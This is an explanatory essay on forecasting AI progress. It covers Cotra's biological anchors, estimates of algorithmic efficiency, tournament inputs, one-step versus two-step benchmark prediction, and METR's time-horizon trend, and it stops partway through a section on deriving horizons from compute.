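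Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. This is slower than the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues cite for the same system. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow test and a general system might need advances on several problems at once. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander argues that image recognition at AlexNet's level was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that the frontier had more room for improvement.

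When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A simple calculation gives a similar shift. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020, and reaching 10³⁶ FLOP requires an increase of 12.5 orders of magnitude. That would take until early 2043 if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or until mid-2032 if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Forecast dates can also change because forecasters revise the requirements. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She expected it sooner than before, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative and because training on short tasks now seemed more likely to be enough.

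Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. It used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute, which Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research had criticised. Those rates turned out to be wrong, and a wider range for algorithmic progress would have given the earlier dates a higher probability.

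### Tournament forecasters' inputs

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in predicting world events, and 89 experts. Some questions corresponded roughly to inputs in the Direct Approach. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's answers into Epoch AI's model and left everything else unchanged:

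| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest run, $ million | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly mattered. Some forecasters argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that companies would run short of data, or that large models were partly a matter of status. They also suggested that researchers might lose interest in algorithmic efficiency or run into a hard limit. The forecasting question on algorithms was about image recognition, so it only roughly matched the model's input.

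The spending forecasts were far too low. A cost of $35 million growing by 11% a year from 2022 would reach about $53 million in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra probably took around $2 billion of computing time. Epoch AI's defaults were also too low, given its later estimate that costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch raised its ranges for spending and algorithms in October 2023. After several revisions, the model's median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of a date after 2084.

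The tournament dates of 2065 and 2052 did not match the participants' own beliefs. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 16%. Changing the inputs lowered the model's probability for 2070 only from 76% to 53%, so most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Epoch AI had other causes. Part of it may come from the survey's definition, which required a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Hadshar thinks the participants would very likely have rejected the model's assumptions, such as the compute requirement. The growth in spending since 2022 is not evidence for or against that part of their scepticism.

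### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models that differ in both algorithms and compute, so their estimates depend on how they separate the effects of the two.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of published models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used combined scores from 38 benchmarks instead. They assumed that

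capability score = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of models that share a training recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

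The weak point is *k*, which comes from three families of Llama models with four models in each. The first two families imply that efficiency grows fourfold or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Extra compute raised scores less in the third family, so the formula assigns more of the overall improvement to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

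Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a bottom-up approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured the effects of individual innovations in experiments, then combined those effects to see how much of the total algorithmic progress they could explain.

| Estimate | What had to stay fixed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7 |
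| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |

The two estimates for predicting text are closer than their annual rates suggest. The 2024 estimate corresponds to a total gain of about 22,000-fold, and the reconstruction from parts to 3,360-fold. Spread over the same 11 years, these are gains of 2.5-fold and 2.1-fold a year. Benchmark scores also include improvements that text prediction misses, such as training models to reason at length. The higher estimate therefore measures something more relevant to dating a capability, but much less precisely.

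### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that a model with all the changes would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient because the changes' effects partly overlapped.

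Even with rough allowances for untested innovations, the gains at this small scale came to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000. The gap seems to arise because some innovations save more compute as training runs grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, networks that process text in order and carry a running memory, to Transformers, which compare all the words in a passage with each other. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute of LSTMs to reach a fairly high error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to a typical 2023 training run of about 10²² FLOP gives a 352-fold saving.

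The other scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increased both equally. By 2023 the change was worth a factor of 3.7, and innovations that work equally well at any scale added 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

which matches the 3,360 to within rounding. In logs, the two scale-dependent innovations, both adopted between 2017 and 2023, account for 88% of the total.

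That percentage comes from a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers fitted their curves to runs starting at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of the compute they extrapolated to. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Developers may not have followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, in which case replacing it saved them less compute. The experiments include no innovations after 2023, so they do not cover reasoning models.

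If the finding is right, measured progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of Transformers that use the same algorithms and grow larger every year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extrapolated the comparison with LSTMs would predict rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed.

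Forecasts of effective compute usually treat compute and efficiency as independent. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale because they lack the data to test whether it does, and *GATE* lists the same simplification among its limitations. The simplification matters little while compute keeps growing at its usual rate, but it matters more if that growth slows.

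Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Now suppose the log growth of compute halves, so that compute grows only √4.5, or 2.1-fold, a year. If efficiency growth doesn't depend on compute growth, effective compute grows by √4.5 × 3, or 6.4-fold. If the log growth of efficiency also halves, effective compute grows by √13.5, or 3.7-fold.

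| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Compute slows, efficiency does not | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Half of efficiency growth slows with compute | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| All efficiency growth slows with compute | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The third row is a more reasonable guess than the last, even though the 88% might seem to favour the last. An innovation can be scale-dependent and still be useful without any further growth in compute. At 2017 compute levels, modern Transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs. On a log scale, that is a little over half of the 3,360-fold total, so only the rest needed larger runs. However, slower growth in compute could also delay the next such innovation, because researchers may not recognise one until they test it at a large scale.

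### The objection that the requirement is unanchored

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors because the amount of computation in a brain, or in the whole of evolution, need not indicate how much an artificial design would take. This objection is more basic than any error in growth rates. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920, and no smooth measure of progress in existing machines would have predicted when that would change. Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

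Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used it to set rough limits on when AGI will arrive. If a brain-sized network with brain-like training would be enough for AGI, the compute it needs is an upper limit, because a better design could only lower the requirement. This reasoning supports a claim that AGI will probably arrive by some date, but not a median estimate of the date.

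Alexander replies that the anchors turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared by early 2026, when Alexander wrote. Reasoning models visibly broke the trend, but he considers them too small a change to count as one.

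The cancellation shows that Cotra's average was robust to dropping some anchors, but the average could still be wrong. The size of the requirement matters more as effective compute approaches it. After six years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP is worth about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach Davidson's median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP in about six years. It would reach 10³¹ FLOP, another requirement Davidson considered, in about one year.

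Even current effective compute is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's is about 9 × 10²⁸ if efficiency gains are 2.1-fold a year. If they are sixfold a year, it is 5 × 10³¹, which already exceeds the lower requirement.

Forecasters can also start from the observed performance of current AI. If a model with 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would put the requirement for all of them at 7 × 10³³ FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute would reach that level in about four years. This method uses a measurement of current AI instead of a guess about brains, but the size of the gap is still a guess.

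### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that current AI performance gives no useful trend for forecasting progress on tasks that AI can't do at all. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero could seem decades or centuries from being solved, and then scores could rise steeply within a few years. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does with minimal competence.

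He gives several examples of forecasters who took the AI of their time as a guide to what would come next. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be most useful where programmers could write down rules for every contingency. Economists later described AI as a technology for making predictions, because the systems of the mid-2010s did that well. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do listed neither programming nor mathematics.

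Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, were exposed to language models and that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Cost savings of 15% on these tasks correspond to a productivity gain of 17.6%, and multiplying that by 4.6% gives about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of existing language models. But the list of exposed tasks excludes everything AI might learn to do during the ten years, and Erdil expects most of the economic gains to come from those tasks. The estimate could therefore be far too low even if every factor was accurate for 2024.

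For those tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had passed that level by 2023. On this view, developers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search, a limit Erdil derives from thermodynamics.

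Erdil then assumes that the compute needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what people have used so far (at most about 10³⁰ FLOP) and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If the cumulative total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to account for uncertainty about the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

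Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, since the amount of searching evolution did is weak evidence of how much engineers will have to do. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, Erdil's lowest estimate of the compute used so far, would reduce the 20% to 16%. The assumption that every order of magnitude up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely matters more. Unlike evolution, which searched blindly, researchers can test ideas deliberately and use extra training compute to make up for a worse algorithm. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to rely on extra compute in this way, so he thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10%, but he doesn't say how much higher.

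## Predicting benchmark scores in one step or two

Forecasters can often check a forecast of a benchmark score within a year, but they can't check a forecast of human-level AI until its date arrives. They predict benchmark scores in two ways. A one-step method fits a curve that predicts the score directly from release date or training compute. A two-step method first predicts an intermediate measure, such as a rating of general ability, and then predicts the score from that measure.

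Comparing one-step and two-step predictions of benchmark scores is a controlled test of the effect of adding an intermediate step, because the input, the models and the target can all stay the same. Rival forecasts of electricity use, by contrast, differed in their data and years as well as their method.

A chain resembles a split of compute into chips and spending in one respect: it replaces one estimate with two, and each brings its own error. But chips and spending are factors of compute, so a 10% error in either makes a 10% error in the product. An intermediate measure is not a part of the score, and no identity links the two. Its error has to pass through a second curve, which can shrink or enlarge it:

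error in score ≈ slope of second curve × error in intermediate measure + error of second curve.

The second curve is usually a sigmoid, σ(*u*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*u*)), an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a score of 50%.

### A backtest on 38 public models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared two one-step methods with four two-step methods. They used 38 language models from a public leaderboard. The models were released between March 2023 and September 2024 and had scores on six benchmarks, including tests of instruction following, graduate-level science and hard mathematics.

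Their one-step formula is

score = σ(*ax* + *b*),

where *x* is the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The two-step version first predicts an intermediate measure *z* with a straight line, then converts it into a score:

*z* = *cx* + *d*

score = σ(*ez* + *f*).

Substituting the first line into the second gives σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which is also a sigmoid in *x*. Both methods therefore fit the same kind of curve, and their forecasts can differ only because they estimate its coefficients from different data. The one-step method uses only frontier models, those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had outperformed. The two-step method fits the straight line to frontier models and the sigmoid to all models, and it also relies on the data used to construct the intermediate measure.

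One of the two intermediate measures was a common capability factor. The factor is the weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, found by principal component analysis. In earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, it accounted for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues calculated the factor without the benchmark they were predicting, and used only data available at the time of each forecast.

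The other measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Ratings are relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast of next year's Elo is a forecast of how a model would do against today's competitors.

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean square errors, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

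| Input | Direct | Through the common factor | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

Using the common factor as an intermediate step reduced the error by a third for forecasts from dates and by 12% for forecasts from compute. Using Elo instead also reduced the error for forecasts from dates, but increased it by two-thirds for forecasts from compute.

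The problem with Elo seems to be predicting it from compute. When Pimpale and colleagues put each model's actual rating into the sigmoid, the error across all models was 0.080, compared with 0.068 for the common factor and 0.102 for compute. Compute may predict Elo poorly because voters reward the training a model gets after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), while the compute figures cover only pretraining.

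The ranking of the methods is tentative, because the main table scores only frontier models, those that set a record when they came out, and there were very few of them. The published data for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, include just four in the three later groups. The average left out any group with no frontier model. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

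### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast future scores by predicting Elo from release dates and benchmark scores from Elo. This method was second-best in the backtest, but it needed only information that companies still publish. They applied it to three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert.

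An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort people put into the prompts and software around the model. With a simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public set-up known to use it reached 62%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low forecast for their own simple set-up and a high forecast for the best score anyone would report.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from an AI Digest survey of 421 people.

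| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The low forecasts of 54% and 55% were for models in a deliberately simple set-up, so they cannot be checked against the best reported scores. The same is true of the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73, which was for lightly elicited agents. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 also covers only five of the seven tasks, so some of the gap may come from the difference in tests.

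The errors look different when measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and scores of 90% on Cybench and 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026. Sigmoids drawn through these dates and the January forecasts put progress roughly three months behind schedule on SWE-bench Verified, six months ahead on Cybench and almost a year and a half ahead on RE-Bench. The 95% interval for reaching 1 on RE-Bench did include part of 2025, but it was so wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, that few outcomes could have contradicted it.

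Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted the curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models. That fits the results on Cybench and RE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the assumption that scores can rise to 100% may have pushed the forecast up. The models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of its problems between them. The scoring rule also matters because, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey accepted only results from a single attempt at each problem. That excluded an early score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3, which was the best of five attempts.

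The survey's median was off by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Cybench, similar to the two-step forecast's errors. Neither comparison shows whether predicting Elo first helped, because Pimpale and colleagues did not publish one-step forecasts for these benchmarks.

### A test with one training recipe

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model had the same basic design and data mixture and was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter.

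Their direct formula predicts accuracy from compute *C*:

−log *Q* = *A* ÷ *C*^α.

*Q* is accuracy corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. *A* and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. If α is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves −log *Q*, which means taking the square root of *Q*. A series of tenfold increases would then take *Q* from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%, so two constants are enough to produce an S-shaped curve.

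The two-stage methods first predict a loss from compute, then convert that loss into accuracy with a straight line or a sigmoid. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Meta used a similar two-stage method to forecast benchmark scores for its Llama 3 models.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted all the methods to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. They also tried a more flexible direct formula, a "broken" power law whose slope can change once.

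| Method | Mean relative error, larger runs | Mean absolute error, points | R², smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 6.4% | 4.7 | 0.974 |

They attribute the difference to compounding errors, in which the step from loss to accuracy amplifies small errors in the step from compute to loss. They add that the two-stage methods often fitted the training data better, which would mean that the problem appeared only when they extrapolated. But in their table, the average R², the share of variation that a fit explains, is lower for both two-stage methods than for either direct one. The claim does hold for their illustrated example, a science test called ARC-Challenge, where the two-stage sigmoid fitted better than the broken power law. If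 the averages are right, though, part of the two-stage methods' weakness was visible before any extrapolation, and compounding errors don't fully explain it.

The 2.0% error also overstates how predictable benchmarks are in general. It equals the average error for five multiple-choice tests in the paper's fuller results, so the comparison with two-stage methods probably covers only those five. Across all 12 benchmarks, the direct power law had an average error of 4.7%, with errors of 9.7% on school mathematics and 13.4% on one programming test. The extrapolation was also short, covering a 6.7-fold increase in training compute, which takes about 14 months at fivefold growth a year.

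The direct methods held up better when Krajewski and colleagues moved the boundary between the runs used for fitting and those used for testing. The two-stage methods needed data from much larger runs before their errors fell reliably below 10%. The sigmoid is one likely weak point, since it is sensitive to the starting values given to the fitting program, according to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026).

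### Why the extra step helped in one test and hurt in the other

The 38 leaderboard models came from many developers, who used different data, algorithms and amounts of later training, so compute is a poor predictor of any one model's scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can substantially shift a model's scores without changing its pretraining compute. Release date is no better a predictor for an individual model, since small and large models come out in the same week.

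The scores were noisy too. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues published, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B scores 38%, probably because the leaderboard's software failed to recognise how the newer model wrote its answers. A factor built from five other benchmarks reduces the effect of such errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, the average of five scores has only 45% of the error of one. The extra step also makes more data usable. When the models are ordered by release date, only about eight of the 38 are on the frontier for MMLU-Pro, so the direct method could fit its curve to about eight points, while the two-step method could fit its sigmoid to all 38.

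None of this applied to Krajewski and colleagues' models. Their runs differed in little except size, and the researchers knew each run's compute exactly, so there was far less noise to average out. The loss came from the same runs as the accuracy, and for a future run it had to be predicted from compute, which the direct method already used. Predicting loss first therefore added a second source of error and almost no new information about the run.

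The content of the intermediate measure seems to matter more than the number of steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which also pools many benchmarks, is closer to the common factor than to a loss, and Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes it as a good predictor of benchmark performance. But an average loss can discard useful detail. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the assumption that this average is enough to predict performance on every task, and instead predicts from the losses on individual tokens and the model's past accuracies.

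An outsider forecasting next year's best models, like Pimpale and colleagues, works with a mix of models and unreliable inputs. A developer planning a larger version of its own model is in a position closer to that of Krajewski and colleagues, and has less reason to predict scores in two steps.

### Newer tests, and models that score near zero

A chained forecast can be accurate even with a controlled recipe. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted an overall benchmark score of 0.3837 for a run of about 10²¹ FLOP, and the observed score was 0.3865. It predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, separately for each of 17 tasks, before combining the results, so errors on individual tasks could cancel. This is only one prediction, and there was no direct forecast to compare it with.

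Forecasting is harder on a benchmark where small models solve almost nothing. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The largest model solved 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while every model below 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2%. A direct sigmoid fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOP underestimated the largest model's score by 12 percentage points.

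A two-step chain, which predicted the loss on worked solutions from compute and then accuracy from that loss, did worse. It missed by 16 to 24 points because it predicted almost no improvement. The loss fell steadily as the models grew, but the second step still had to be fitted to accuracy scores near zero, the same problem the direct method faced.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then added 11 stronger models from other developers to the data for the second step. This fixed the sigmoid, but the largest Delphi model lay near the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in the loss predicted in the first step became large errors in accuracy. Loss can be forecast well. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's own forecasts for seven large runs missed by an average of 0.018 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), compared with 0.149 for a standard scaling law. Those figures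 are for loss on general text, so they don't measure how well the team could have predicted the loss on mathematics solutions.

The method that van Adrichem and colleagues propose adds information instead of another link. They make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. They then fit one curve to compute and the hint level *H* together:

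score = σ(β₁ log *C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

with an adjustable floor and ceiling, and read off the forecast at *H* = 0. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they predicted its score to within 3 points. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

These forecasts need careful data, including a correct worked solution to every problem. Such solutions will be harder to get as benchmarks move towards problems that people struggle to solve. For the Delphi models, van Adrichem and colleagues also averaged the results of several training runs for most model sizes. With a single run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

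As a check, Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a useless kind of hint, which gives the model the right answer with probability *H*. Its score is then *H* + (1 − *H*) × its unaided score. Scores rise smoothly with *H*, but the forecasts were very poor because the new scores can be calculated from the old ones and so add no information. They prove that no hint of this kind can improve on the best forecast from unaided scores. Part of a worked solution can add information, because two models that both score zero unaided may differ in how well they can finish it.

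## The time-horizon trend and a forecast built from compute growth

Scores on ordinary benchmarks become less informative as they approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, instead uses a measure with no upper limit, based on how long tasks take people. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The simplest forecast assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at this rate. Another forecast predicts the horizon from the growth of compute and assumes that this growth will slow, which puts some milestones years later.

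### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

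log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The constant *a* reflects the AI's ability, and *b* is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* = *a* ÷ *b*.

If an AI has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 0.6, the curve predicts 77% success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes, which is the AI's 80% horizon.

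A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI works on them. AIs usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

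The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. Ududec (2025) found this puzzling, since high reliability might seem harder to improve. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* treats a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed. In the simplest case, every step has the same chance of success *s*, and a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. The 50% horizon is then always 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8), so both grow at the same rate. In this model, doubling the horizon requires roughly halving the chance of failure at each step.

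### The trend and its revision

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
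| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The growth rate therefore depends on which tasks are included, much as the trend in training compute depends on which models are included.

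Forecasts based on the long-run trend soon proved too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

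METR published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year of growth from there gives 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and about 90 hours at the rate since 2024. A 40-hour week is closest to the figure from the rate since 2023.

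### What the tasks can and cannot measure

The longest horizons are the least certain, because the set contains few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other times are estimates. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The November update added much longer tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

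A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An AI's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

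This suggests that some of the growth measured since 2023 was easier to achieve because GPT-4 started at only about four minutes. That low starting point doesn't explain the recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, which is one doubling every 3.7 months.

The most serious limitation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and easy to score. In the November update, METR also tested AIs on work that needs judgment. In one test, AIs designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

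*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates time horizons on METR's scale from models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores and compares them with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours was 46%, which implies a 50% horizon of only two or three hours on its own work.

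A constant gap would not affect a growth forecast, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. If *b* is 0.6, as in the example above, the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October corresponds to the horizon doubling every four months. This assumes that OpenAI's staff kept giving the agents the same kinds of tasks, which may not be true.

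### Deriving the horizon from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the calendar with two equations:

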